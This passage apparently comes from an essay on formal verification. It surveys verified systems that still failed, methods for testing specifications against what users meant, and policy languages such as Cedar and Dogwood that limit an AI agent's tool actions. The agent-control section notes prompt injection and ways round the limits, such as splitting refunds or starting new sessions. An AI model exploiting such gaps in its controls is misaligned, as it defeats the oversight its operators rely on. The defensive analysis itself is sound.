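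Wi-Fi's handshake and encryption each had a security proof, but nobody had proved that they were secure together. De Moura claims that people can verify each piece of a system separately and know that the whole is sound, provided the pieces share a specification. Wi-Fi's proofs did not meet that condition because they had no shared requirement that a device install each key only once. When different teams prove different parts, everyone may overlook a missing requirement like this one.

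Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) points out that the written standard did not formally describe the steps each device goes through, so programmers relied on scattered fragments of pseudocode, which led to the vulnerable behaviour. Some programmers added worse faults. On Android 6, for example, repeating the third message made the phone install an all-zero key.

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a fix for KRACK, then found new variants of the attack in 2018 that got around it. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. The model includes the handshake, the encryption and other mechanisms that interact with them, from a standard of more than 3,000 pages. The analysis gave the first formal argument that the patched protocol is secure.

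### Where the faults were

These faults came from requirements missing from the specification, bugs in the trusted base's software, or machine or network behavior that the model excluded.

| Fault | Place | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip's archive crash | Specification | Nobody had stated any requirement for the archive reader |
| IronFleet's repeated requests | Specification | It did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
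| KRACK | Specification | The proofs covered the key's secrecy but not its installation |
| Lean's memory overflow | Trusted base | The runtime miscalculated a size |
| CompCert's six front-end bugs | Trusted base | Unverified code misread C programs |
| IronFleet's false success reports | Trusted base | The build tool ignored a crash |
| Verdi's lost snapshots | Trusted base | Unverified code erased data too early |
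| CompCert's two PowerPC bugs | Environment | The real instruction had less space than the modelled one |
| Verdi's crash on long lists | Environment | The real machine had limited memory |
| Chapar's repeated updates | Environment | The real network could repeat messages |

Some of these could go in another row. Chapar's developers said its guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, which puts the fault in the environment. But they also suggested changing how the program sends messages, which would be a repair to the trusted base.

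Specification faults are probably more common than these studies suggest. A fuzzer can detect crashes and corrupted memory without any information about the program's purpose. It would not have detected the requirement missing from IronFleet's specification, because the program behaved correctly. To find that omission, the researchers had to know what users expect from such a system.

### Extending the proof downwards

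Developers can shrink the trusted base by verifying more of the layers beneath the program. The original seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the C compiler was correct. For some chips, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C program, so a compiler bug can't go unnoticed. But users then have to compile the kernel with particular settings and trust several more verification tools, two of which the developers consider less reliable than Isabelle.

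Amazon uses SampCert, a verified Lean program, to protect people's privacy by adding random noise to their data. SampCert's developers wrote their own tool to extract the finished program so that they wouldn't have to rely on Lean's compiler. Lean's developers acknowledge that this tool is now part of the trusted base. Using it instead of the compiler is worthwhile only if it is easier to check.

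Each lower layer also makes the model more complicated. Reading from memory changes nothing in an ordinary model, but on a real chip it can change what is in the caches, so a proof that includes caches has to track those changes throughout the kernel. seL4's developers believe they could eliminate each of their software assumptions in principle, and they once verified an earlier version of the start-up code. But they say combining all this work in a single framework remains a serious scientific challenge. Even then, a faulty chip or a cosmic ray could change what is in memory.

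AI systems may make the additional proofs much easier to produce, but somebody still has to find out how the chip or network behaves. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof about a PowerPC instruction, but it can't detect that the real instruction has only 16 bits for a number.

Testing the boundary often takes less work. Fonseca and colleagues found most of the faults in a few hundred lines of code between the verified parts and everything else, so they wrote tests for that code and for the specifications and tools. The tests repeated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes, and gave the verifiers programs that should fail verification. They detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the three they missed was Verdi's crash on long lists, which happens only when a server has fallen half a million requests behind.

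## Ways to test a specification against what was meant

No algorithm can confirm that a specification matches the user's intention, as Lahiri notes in *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization* (2024). But people can test a specification, as they test a program, by comparing it with something else meant to express the same intention, such as a worked example, an English sentence or another specification. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and someone has to work out which.

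Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, uses a small function called add1 as an example. It should add one to every number in a list, so [0, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. If v is the input list, the specification is:

`for every position i in result: result[i] = v[i] + 1`

This specification is too weak, though the flaw is easy to miss when reading it. A program that adds one to each number in the list meets it, and a verifier can prove that it does.

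### Known answers and expected consequences

The simplest method needs some inputs with known answers, but no program. The tester checks that the specification accepts each right answer, then changes the answer and checks that the specification rejects the changed version. For the input [0, 1, 2], the add1 specification correctly accepts [1, 2, 3] and rejects [1, 2, 4]. But it also accepts [1, 2] and the empty list, because it requires each number in the result to be correct but doesn't require the result to be as long as the input.

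A tester can also try to prove something that ought to follow from the specification. If add1 adds one to every number, the result must have the same length as the input. The verifier can't prove this, which suggests that a requirement is missing. A failed proof is weaker evidence than an accepted wrong answer, since the property may follow from the specification but be too hard for the verifier to prove. The tester can also try to prove something that should not follow, such as that the precondition is always false. If that proof succeeds, the specification is vacuous.

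Automatic versions of the known-answer method can catch faults that experts miss. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri reports that one such version found three Dafny specifications that people had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones, which he attributes to copy-paste errors. The results depend on the choice of examples. *Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* describes a system that splits a request into individual requirements and generates tests for each, so a failed test shows which part of the specification needs repair.

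Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, measured how much testing against known answers misses. They had five AI models write specifications and proofs for 762 Rust functions, using several workflows, and studied 7,081 results that Verus had accepted. Testing with about 15 examples per function revealed faults in 23.6 percent of these specifications. Another 4,749 passed every example, but Verus could prove equivalence to a reference specification for only 63 percent of them. Some of the rest may also be equivalent, because Verus can fail to prove a true statement.

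The researchers also took specifications that matched their references and altered each one in a known way. The examples detected 771 of the 943 altered versions, but the detection rate depended heavily on the kind of change.

| Change to the specification | Altered versions detected |
|---|---|
| Allows fewer inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Allows more inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Allows more outputs | 334 of 415 |
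| Allows fewer outputs | 0 of 72 |

An example explains the last row. Suppose a specification for sorting customers by town also requires alphabetical order within each town, which nobody asked for. If the program that supplied the known answers happens to keep names alphabetical, all of those answers meet the extra requirement, so checking the specification against them doesn't reveal that it is too strict.

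Badly chosen examples caused some of the other misses. One function required a number N to be positive and a list to have exactly N items. When the researchers deleted "N is positive", the examples did not reveal the change, because every forbidden input in the set also had a list of the wrong length. Each forbidden input should break only one rule, so that the examples can reveal when that rule is missing.

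### Breaking the program on purpose

Mutation testing starts with a program that meets its specification. A tool makes a small change to the program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program behaves differently but still passes, the specification allows both behaviours.

Ji's altered version of add1 removes the last number before returning the list. Given [0, 1, 2], it returns [1, 2]. The verifier accepts the altered program because every number that remains is correct. This reveals the same fault that the known-answer method found, but nobody had to think of a list that was too short. Requiring the result to be as long as the input makes the verifier reject the program.

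Some surviving changes are harmless, since a sorting specification should accept two programs that sort in different ways. Ji therefore runs the project's ordinary tests on each survivor. If the altered add1 fails a test that expects [1, 2, 3], someone evidently cared about the missing number, so the gap in the specification is probably a mistake. If a survivor passes all the tests, a person usually has to examine it.

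Ji built a tool called FAST to do this and tried it on two codebases whose specifications were written by dedicated verification experts. One was the Diem Payment Network, a digital payment system with about 2,000 lines of core code. FAST found 404 places to make a change, and 16 altered versions passed verification. Thirteen of these revealed omissions in the specification, which its maintainers fixed. Of the other three, one behaved like the original and two changed details that the specification had left open on purpose.

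One serious omission involved the sequence number in the sender's account. Diem adds 1 to this number after each transaction, which stops an attacker from submitting the same transaction again. When FAST changed the 1 to a 0, the verifier still accepted the program, but an ordinary unit test caught the change.

The second codebase was s2n, Amazon's implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. FAST found 6,772 places to make a change, and each verification run took tens of minutes, so trying them all was impractical. Instead, the tool kept altered programs that came closer to passing verification or triggered new kinds of error, and altered them further. After 72 hours it had 348 survivors. Ji examined 22 of them, and 21 exposed gaps. In one, FAST had reversed a check so that the program used a memory address only when it was empty, which would cause a crash. Neither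 the specification nor the tests ruled this out.

The 21 out of 22 figure can't be generalized to all 348 survivors, because Ji gave priority to those that failed a test. Still, the results show that expert-written specifications for security-critical code can have many gaps, and that a fairly simple tool can find them.

Mutation testing can detect a specification that is too loose but not one that is too strict, since a stricter specification rejects more of the altered programs. It can also miss gaps in the specification of a program with loops. A small change to a loop may make the old loop invariant false, so the verifier rejects the program even if it still meets the postcondition.

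### Translating the specification back into English

Another method translates the formal text back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original request. Claimcheck does this for Dafny. Fernanda announced it in *New open tool* as a hackathon project by her colleague Nada. The user supplies an English requirement and a lemma that is meant to express it. By default, one Claude model translates the lemma into English without access to the requirement, and a second Claude model compares the translation with the requirement. The tool then marks the pair as confirmed or disputed.

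Translated back into English, the add1 specification might read "each number in the result is one more than the number in the same position in the input". The request was "add one to every number in the list". A careful reader would notice that the translation covers only the numbers in the result, which could leave out some numbers from the input. A translator who had already seen the request could easily write "every number goes up by one" and hide the fault.

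Socket's *claimcheck* page gives the developers' own benchmark results for 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, eight of them deliberately wrong.

| Arrangement | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| One model translates and another compares | 104 of 108, over three runs |
| One model does both steps in a single prompt | 31 of 36 |
| Claude Code sees everything at once | 25 of 36 |

The developers credit the separation between translator and requirement. This is plausible, but the arrangements also differed in their prompts and in how many lemmas a model handled at once. As a baseline, a tool that confirmed every pair would be right 28 times out of 36, which is better than Claude Code's score. The best arrangement judged wrong lemmas 24 times over its three runs. If all four of its errors were on those lemmas, it missed one in six. The wrong lemmas had fairly blatant faults, such as being true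 of everything, so subtler faults could be harder to catch.

A back-translation can also hide a mistake in a definition. One of claimcheck's sample lemmas states that a counter m is at least 0 whenever `Inv(m)` holds, where `Inv` describes the valid states. In English this becomes "in every valid state, the counter is not negative", which sounds right even if `Inv` is defined so that no state is valid.

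Longer texts make the comparison harder. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, for example, translate written policies into logic, and a policy can be ambiguous in many places. To interpret an accuracy figure for this kind of translation, readers need to know who decided what each policy meant.

### Writing the specification twice

If two people independently write specifications from the same request, a verifier can try to prove that each implies the other. Suppose a second person writes a specification for add1 and remembers to require that the input and output lists have equal lengths. The verifier can prove that her specification implies the original, but not the reverse, because the original accepts [1, 2] as the result for [0, 1, 2].

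Ji uses this idea to define a gap. When a program meets two specifications that aren't equivalent, the difference between them marks a possible gap. Ji considers hiring a second team too expensive for routine use and treats mutation testing as a cheap substitute.

AI agents may make it practical to write a second specification, if they work separately. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes a study of programs that send some of their work to a language model. One agent reads only a description of the program and writes down what each call to the model should guarantee. Another agent reads only the code and writes down what the program actually enforces.

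Wang and colleagues compared their 7,081 AI-written specifications with references in this way. Verus failed to prove at least one of the necessary implications for 3,765 of them. This method flagged all but six of the 1,672 specifications that had failed on known answers, along with more than 2,000 others. But for 2,083 of the flagged specifications, the only evidence was a failed proof, with no example showing a real difference, so someone has to check each one.

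Sometimes the mistake was in the reference specification. For example, the reference for a function that returns the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array. Eleven AI-written specifications did, so all of them counted as different from the reference. After the researchers added the requirement, Verus proved ten of the eleven equivalent to the reference. The researchers also picked out 61 of the 762 references because they looked suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of those. That rate applies only to the suspicious references, but it shows that treating a reference as the right answer can be misleading.

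### Asking the user about a disputed input

All these comparisons can leave open which version the user wanted. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, finds this out by asking:

1. The user makes a request, such as "find the shared elements from two lists".
2. A language model writes several programs and some tests.
3. The system looks for inputs on which the programs disagree. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], one program might return [2] and another [2, 2].
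4. It asks the user whether [2, 2] is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined.
5. If the answer is no, the system discards the programs that keep the repeated 2.

Someone with two specifications could do the same by having a solver search for an input on which they differ. The user never has to read any logic, and each answer adds information the model didn't have.

In a controlled study of 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small, and it measured how well people judged programs, not whether a formal specification matched their intention. Benchmark problems also have settled answers, so a customer with a vague idea of what she wants might find TiCoder's questions harder, although discovering that she hasn't decided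 is also useful.

### Comparing the specification with recorded behaviour

A tester can record what a running system does and check whether the specification predicts it. Dubray (2026) did this in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* with the payment software he built for his own restaurant. Each recording contains the state of a payment, an action such as a declined card, and the state that followed. The specification has to produce the following state exactly from the first state and the action.

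Dubray collected 101 of these steps from 23 scenarios. Handwritten specifications in three formats predicted all 101. When he deleted either of two important rules, the specification failed on exactly the three steps that involved that rule, so the recordings could detect those omissions. He then had seven AI models write specifications from the source code, five times in each format. Claude Fable 5 got every step right in all three formats. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95.8 percent when it wrote a plain JavaScript function, but 0 percent in a more elaborate format, because it connected the actions wrongly, so none of them ran. Most of its rules were still correct, so a low score doesn't always mean that the rules are mostly wrong.

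A perfect score doesn't mean that the specification describes what anyone wanted, either. In two of the recorded scenarios, the software accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. A specification had to reproduce this fault to predict all 101 steps. After Dubray fixed the software and recorded it again, his original specification failed on the six steps whose behaviour had changed.

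To find such faults, he had to write separate requirements, such as a rule that every successful charge must be recorded. A model checker, which explores every state a model can reach, then tested the payment process against them. It found, for example, that if a staff member cancelled at the wrong moment, the customer could still pay while the till showed the sale as cancelled.

### When every check shares a misreading

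Dubray made his recordings with an emulator, software that imitates the payment company's service. When the till sends the same payment request twice, the service refuses the second one and identifies the existing payment in its reply. The till's code looked for the payment's ID in a particular error field, and the emulator put it there. A single experiment on the company's own test service showed that the ID was actually inside a link, so the code for recovering from a repeated request could never have worked. Dubray had used Claude for the payment code, the models of that code and the audit, and the emulator came from the same project. They all contained the mistake, so comparing them with one another could not have exposed it. Dubray calls this a correlated-oracle failure.

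The same thing can happen when one AI model checks its own specification. Suppose a user makes the ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. The user wants every number that appears more than once removed entirely, but the model's specification keeps one copy of each. Another copy of the model accurately translates the specification as "the result contains each number from the input exactly once". A third copy compares this with "remove duplicates" and finds no conflict, because it misreads the request in the same way. If the model also supplies a known answer, that answer will contain the same mistake. Hiding the request from the translator doesn't help, because the translation is already accurate.

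Each method has its own version of this problem.

| Method | How a shared misreading gets through |
|---|---|
| Known answers | Whoever misread the request also supplied the answers |
| Mutation testing | The program leaves out the same requirement as the specification, so there is nothing to break |
| Back-translation | The model that compares the two texts reads the request as the specification's author did |
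| Second specification | Both authors make the same assumption |
| Disputed inputs | Every candidate program follows the same reading, so the user never gets a question |
| Recorded behaviour | The recordings come from a system or emulator with the same fault |

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that AI judges can score specifications too highly when they lack outside information. A model that saw only the program, proof and specification gave the 7,081 accepted specifications an average score of 0.93 out of 1 for matching the intended behaviour. The average fell to 0.78 when the model compared each specification with its reference instead. Verus proved only 47 percent equivalent to their references. These numbers measure different things, so the gaps between them aren't error rates. But a judge that infers the intention from the program will find few mismatches with the specification,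 since Verus has already proved that the two agree.

Using a different model, or a person who hasn't seen the first specification, makes a shared misreading less likely but can't rule it out. A single wrong answer that the specification accepts reveals a mismatch, but proving a match would require comparing the specification with the whole intention, which nobody has written down.

### What human reviewers add

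People can supply facts that are missing from every file. An early version of Dubray's repair issued refunds automatically. Then, as the restaurant's owner, he pointed out that the till could not limit refunds to particular employees, so the change would have let any employee issue one. He removed the automatic refunds. The model checker could not have found this problem, because the problem depended on whom the restaurant trusted with money.

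Human review takes a lot of effort, though. FAST's automatic classification left a person to judge 6 of the 16 surviving Diem changes and 6 of the 22 that Ji examined for s2n. Wang and colleagues had two judges assess each of the 61 suspicious references, and then an expert reviewed every label. At that rate, reviewing thousands of AI-written specifications would take more effort than most projects can spare.

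Reviewers also miss things. Experts wrote the Diem and s2n specifications, and experts translating published theorems into Lean by hand still got some wrong. Omissions in a formula are hard to spot, partly because a reader who knows what was meant tends to fill them in without noticing.

A concrete case is much easier to judge than a specification. Almost anyone can say whether [1, 2] is an acceptable result of adding one to every number in [0, 1, 2], and the answer settles whether the add1 specification is too weak. Reviewers should therefore probably use most of their time to answer such questions, while software searches for the cases. To check facts about the outside world, someone has to test the real service, as Dubray did. Reviewers still have to read the specification of anything important themselves, because a search may never find the case that matters.

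## Guarantees that hold without a complete specification

People can sometimes prove that a program does what they want without writing down everything they want. They need two formal conditions: one strict enough that any program meeting it is acceptable, and one basic enough that every acceptable program meets it.

For example, a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, and the owner wants every refund to be reasonable. She can't define "reasonable" for every case, but she is sure about some of them. Condition A is that the customer returned the item unused within 30 days and got back exactly the price paid. Any refund that meets A is reasonable. Condition B is that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid, since a larger refund is never reasonable. A proof that every refund meets A would show that every refund is reasonable, while a single refund that breaks B would show that the agent had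 failed. A full refund for a kettle that broke on day 40 meets B but not A, so the two conditions don't determine whether it is reasonable.

If U is again the set of acceptable programs, this bracketing argument has the form ⟦A⟧ ⊆ U ⊆ ⟦B⟧. No proof can establish either inclusion, so the owner has to judge that A is sufficient and B is necessary, and she can be wrong. For example, a customer who buys a camera and returns it unused every month, just to collect loyalty points, meets condition A each time.

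B is like most specifications. Councilman and colleagues expect even a good specification to admit some unwanted programs. They built a tool called Astrogator for AI-written programs that configure servers. The user confirms a formal query written in something close to ordinary English, and the tool checks the programs against it. On 21 tasks, it verified 83 percent of the correct programs and identified 92 percent of the incorrect ones.

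### Kreisel's squeezing argument

There is usually a gap between the sufficient condition and the necessary one. In an example from the philosopher Peter Smith's "Squeezing arguments" (2010), every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet. Most men are between those heights, so the two conditions don't settle whether they are tall. "Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs" (1967), by the logician Georg Kreisel, describes a case where a theorem closes the gap. Philosophers now call this kind of reasoning a squeezing argument.

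Kreisel's subject was logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its non-logical words mean. For example, "All whales are mammals, and Moby Dick is a whale, so Moby Dick is a mammal" is valid. "Some mammals are whales, and some mammals are dogs, so some whales are dogs" is invalid, because if "mammals" means whole numbers, "whales" means even numbers and "dogs" means odd numbers, the premises are true and the conclusion is false. This is a counterexample among the whole numbers.

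Peter Smith's version of the argument has three steps, and applies to arguments in first-order logic:

1. **If an argument has a formal proof, it is valid.** A reader can inspect each rule of the proof system and see that it never leads from truth to falsehood. A chain of such steps can't either.
2. **If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample among the whole numbers.** People may disagree about which large or strange collections of objects can supply a counterexample, but the whole numbers surely can.
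3. **If an argument has no counterexample among the whole numbers, it has a formal proof.** This is a theorem, which follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

The steps form a circle, so the provable arguments, the valid arguments and the arguments without a numerical counterexample are the same. Showing this does not require a formal definition of validity. Kreisel's own second step compared validity with truth in every structure built from sets, which requires a stronger assumption than the numerical version does.

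Only the third step is mathematics. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, show that Kreisel treated the first step almost as an axiom, which people accepted when they accepted the rules of logic. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, notes that, in general, someone has to affirm a relationship between the informal concept and the formal ones, and that this part of the "proof" is not mathematical.

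Peter Smith adds that Kreisel's argument works only after people have sharpened the informal concept of validity. For example, "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid if the premise only has to be impossible without the conclusion, but invalid if the argument must also hold when "water" means something else. Some logicians also deny that a contradiction implies unrelated statements, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Smith argues that untrained intuition doesn't settle such questions, so people first have to choose one way of sharpening the concept. Kreisel's argument shows that the chosen concept is precise enough to fix exactly which arguments are valid, but not that everyone had that concept in mind all along.

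One of the two informal steps can be harder than the other. In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Peter Smith tries the same method on the idea of a function that someone can compute by following fixed rules. The sufficient condition is easy, because anyone with enough time and paper can carry out the steps of a computer program. The necessary condition is harder, because Turing's analysis assumed a workspace with a fixed shape, but people doing long calculations add sheets of paper and throw others away. Smith therefore looks for a looser condition.

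With software, it is usually easy to name things that no acceptable program would do, but a user might reject a program for reasons nobody has listed. The most common partial guarantees are therefore necessary conditions for a program to be acceptable.

### Properties that almost every program should have

Some necessary conditions require hardly any knowledge of what a program is for:

- **Memory safety:** the program reads and writes only memory that it has reserved and not yet released.
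- **Termination:** the program stops for every permitted input.
- **No undefined behaviour:** the program never performs an operation whose result the programming language leaves completely open, such as dividing a whole number by zero in C.

The proof about the largest item in a list included two such conditions. The loop had to stop, and the program had to read only items that exist. A verifier can derive both without being given the requirement that the result is the largest item, as long as it can assume that the list isn't empty.

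These properties don't guarantee that an answer is right. The program that ignores its list and returns a huge number has all three. A program that terminates can still take 77 years, like the one that sorts by trying every order. Termination is also not always desirable. A web server should keep running until someone stops it, so the useful requirement is that it finishes handling each request.

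### Agreement with an existing program

Two programs P and Q are equivalent if P(x) = Q(x) for every input x. A proof of equivalence lets programmers replace one program with the other without specifying what either is for, as with De Moura's slow and fast programs. If people are happy with P, the proof gives them good reason to be happy with Q.

Compilers need a similar guarantee, that the machine code behaves as the source program specifies. CompCert's developers proved this once for most of their compiler, whereas seL4's tool checks each compiled kernel separately. Strict equivalence is often too strong a requirement, because C sometimes allows several results, such as when it doesn't fix the order of two calculations. The machine code then has to produce one of those results.

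An equivalence proof also guarantees that the new program has the old program's faults. The restaurant software that Dubray tested once accepted $16.80 for a $21.80 order. If someone had rewritten it and proved the two versions equivalent, the new version would have undercharged customers in the same way. A programmer who fixes the fault during the rewrite can't prove full equivalence, but she can prove that the versions agree on every order except the ones the old software got wrong. She then has to specify only what should happen to those orders.

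The proof also covers only what it counts as output, which may not include running time.

### Noninterference

To state that a program keeps secrets, people need to say which of its inputs are secret and which of its outputs an outsider can see. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property of this kind in 1982 and called it noninterference. In a simple version, a program receives a secret input h and a public input l, and P(h, l) is the output that outsiders see. The program satisfies noninterference if:

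**for all h₁, h₂ and l, P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l)**

In other words, changing the secret never changes what an outsider sees. Consider a program that takes an employee's salary as its secret input:

```
if salary > 50000:
    print("A")
else:
    print("B")
```

Noninterference requires that changing only a program's secret inputs never changes its public outputs. A program that prints B for a secret salary of 40,000 and A for one of 60,000 violates this property, even though it never prints the salary itself. Someone watching a single run would see just one letter and couldn't tell that it depended on the salary. A tester can find the leak by comparing two runs, and a proof of noninterference covers every possible pair.

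Many useful programs can't satisfy this definition. A login screen has to reveal whether a guess matches the password, so each wrong guess gives away a little information. Encrypted messages also differ when the key differs, even if nobody can read them. Programmers handle these cases by specifying what the program may reveal, and they can get the exceptions wrong like any other part of a specification.

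Noninterference also depends on what counts as visible. The encryption library in de Moura's example, which leaks its key through timing, could satisfy a definition that ignores running time. To rule out the leak, the definition would have to treat running time as an output and also require T(h₁, l) = T(h₂, l).

### Strict limits on an AI agent's actions

A shop can't specify everything an AI agent should do with a customer's request, but it can specify which actions the agent may take. If those actions are restricted tightly enough, even a badly behaved agent can do only limited damage.

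Amazon released Cedar, a language for writing such limits, in 2023. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), a Cedar policy is a finite set of "permit" and "forbid" rules. Each rule covers who is acting, what they are doing and what they are doing it to, and can include further conditions. In March 2026, AWS announced a service that checks AI agents' requests against Cedar policies (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts and evaluates each request before the tool can act.

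AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as untrusted, because it can make things up and attackers can hide instructions in the text it reads. In the post's example, one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". The gateway will therefore refuse a $600 refund and a $100 refund on day 120, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to request them.

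Formal methods support this arrangement in two places. The first is the engine that applies the rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) explains that the company models the engine formally, proves safety and correctness properties of the model, and tests that the Rust code matches it. Lean FRO's *About* dates the release of Cedar's Lean verification to April 2024. The proofs cover the model, so confidence that the running code matches it still depends on tests.

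The second place is the policies themselves. A tool translates them into logical formulas and looks for mistakes, such as these examples from AWS:

- **A rule that permits nothing.** It requires a customer to be both a gold member and a platinum member, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or".
- **A rule that permits everything.** It allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100.
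- **Rules that conflict.** One permits gold members' refunds under $100, but another forbids their refunds under $500, so the first has no effect.

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. In one example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then adds a condition so that the block applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the policy, although it looks stricter, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The tool reports that the new version permits more discounts and exactly the same refunds. The comparison proves that the two versions are equivalent for refunds, and it needs no definition of a good discount.

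None of these checks can establish whether $500 is a sensible limit for the shop or whether the information in a request is true. In AWS's discount example, the customer's membership level comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. If a customer orders five items and the model supplies 50, the request meets a rule that requires at least 50. Someone has to make the discount tool check the real order.

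### Limits that are too loose, or too strict

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). An agent forbidden to issue a $2,000 refund could still issue five $400 refunds. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives similar cases, including an agent that looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account.

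Amazon's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules that can refer to what an agent has already done. A Dogwood rule can keep a running total of refunds, or require the account number in a transfer to match the one an earlier search returned. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules use the history of a policy session. An agent that could start a new session for each refund might therefore get around a limit on the total, unless the shop also kept a total across sessions.

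Policies can also be too strict, which is easy to miss because a system that blocks everything never permits a harmful action. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate an 88-rule written policy into Cedar rules. Hong and colleagues had earlier written the policy for AI agents that handle medical records and hand-coded safeguards for 23 of its rules. Automatic checks caught problems such as invalid syntax and contradictory rules, and a second model judged whether the Cedar rules matched the written policy.

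Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of agents to see what the Cedar rules would have blocked. Even when the agents had the hand-coded safeguards, Cedar blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs in which someone had tried to make the agent break the policy. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, probably rightly. But Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and a single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 86.

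The result may not be as bad for the agents as it looks. The two rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before changing a record. An agent working under these rules might have learned from a refusal and asked for confirmation, which a recording can't do. The researchers measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their jobs, so their results can't settle this. They do report from field testing that overly narrow policies can lead developers to turn the protection off altogether.

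Cedar can deny requests to read records as well as to change them, and 82 of the 167 blocked runs contained no attempted change. However, it can't stop an agent from giving a doctor bad advice in conversation, because that doesn't use a tool. It also has no effect on actions that bypass the gateway.

### Proofs that depend on a monitored assumption

Many proofs show that a system is safe if an assumption E about its surroundings holds. Sometimes a program called a run-time monitor can check E while the system runs, which lets the system refuse a task or switch to a safer mode when E fails.

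Some assumptions are easy to monitor. The original theorem about lean-zip covered data smaller than one gigabyte, so a program can check each file's size and refuse any that are too large.

Physical assumptions are harder. Ignoring reaction time, a warehouse cart that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres. If its sensor always detects an obstacle at least half a metre away, a proof can show that the cart never hits anything stationary. But on a wet floor the cart might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 2 metres to stop.

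A monitor could measure the braking at every stop and limit the cart to 1 metre per second whenever the brakes were that weak. The stopping distance would then be 1²/(2 × 1), which is half a metre again. But the monitor might first detect the wet floor while the cart is braking for an obstacle, when it is too late for a lower speed limit to help. A useful monitor has to detect a broken assumption early enough for the system to respond.

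The safer mode also needs a proof, based on weaker assumptions that still hold when the original ones fail. An aircraft can't simply stop, as a cart often can. The monitor and its sensors also become part of the trusted base, since a faulty sensor could report good braking on a wet floor. Some assumptions can fail without producing anything the monitor can measure. For example, an attacker may learn a key by timing a program without changing the program's behaviour.

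### Adding up the risks

A proof about a program can leave people with an unwanted outcome if the axioms are false, the checker accepts a false proof, the specification omits something that matters, or the environment (including the compiler and machine) differs from the model. If none of these happens, the program does what people wanted. The chance of an unwanted outcome is therefore at most the sum of the four chances:

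**P(unwanted outcome) ≤ P(axioms fail) + P(checker fails) + P(specification fails) + P(environment assumptions fail)**

This holds even when the failures are related, such as when one AI model misreads a request and then writes both the specification and its tests. Adding the chances counts any overlap more than once, which can only make the total too high.

The numbers below are illustrative. The second column shows the starting risks, the third shows the risks with a checker 100 times more reliable, and the fourth shows them with the risk from the specification halved.

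| Source of failure | Starting risk | Better checker | Better specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Checker | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Specification | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Environment | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Upper limit on the total | 6.0101% | 6.0002% | 3.5101% |

Making the checker 100 times better lowers the limit by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Even perfect axioms, a perfect checker and a perfectly modelled environment would leave the limit at 5 percent, because the doubt about the specification would remain. With four terms, the limit is always between one and four times the largest, so it usually makes sense to work on that term first.

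The sum is only an upper limit, because a programmer may write a good sorting function even if its specification also allows one that always returns an empty list.

Anyone using actual error rates also has to choose the right one, especially when an AI system is searching for proofs. In the earlier example of 1,000 open problems, 5 percent of the formal statements had a loophole, but 80 percent of the accepted proofs settled the wrong question. For someone holding an accepted proof, the relevant figure is 80 percent, because the 5 percent figure describes a statement picked at random, before a prover has searched for easy ones.

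The sum also shows why narrow guarantees are attractive. Suppose a team proves only memory safety, and the chance of misstating it is 0.1 percent. With the other starting risks unchanged, the limit falls from about 6 percent to 1.1 percent, and the environment becomes the largest term. But the new limit applies only to the chance of a memory error, so the program could still be quite likely to charge customers the wrong amount.

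### Whether the easy properties matter

An obvious objection is that people may prove what is easy to specify and neglect what they care about. IronFleet's repeated requests and the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi both support this objection, and Dubray's restaurant software could have been completely memory-safe and still accepted too little money.

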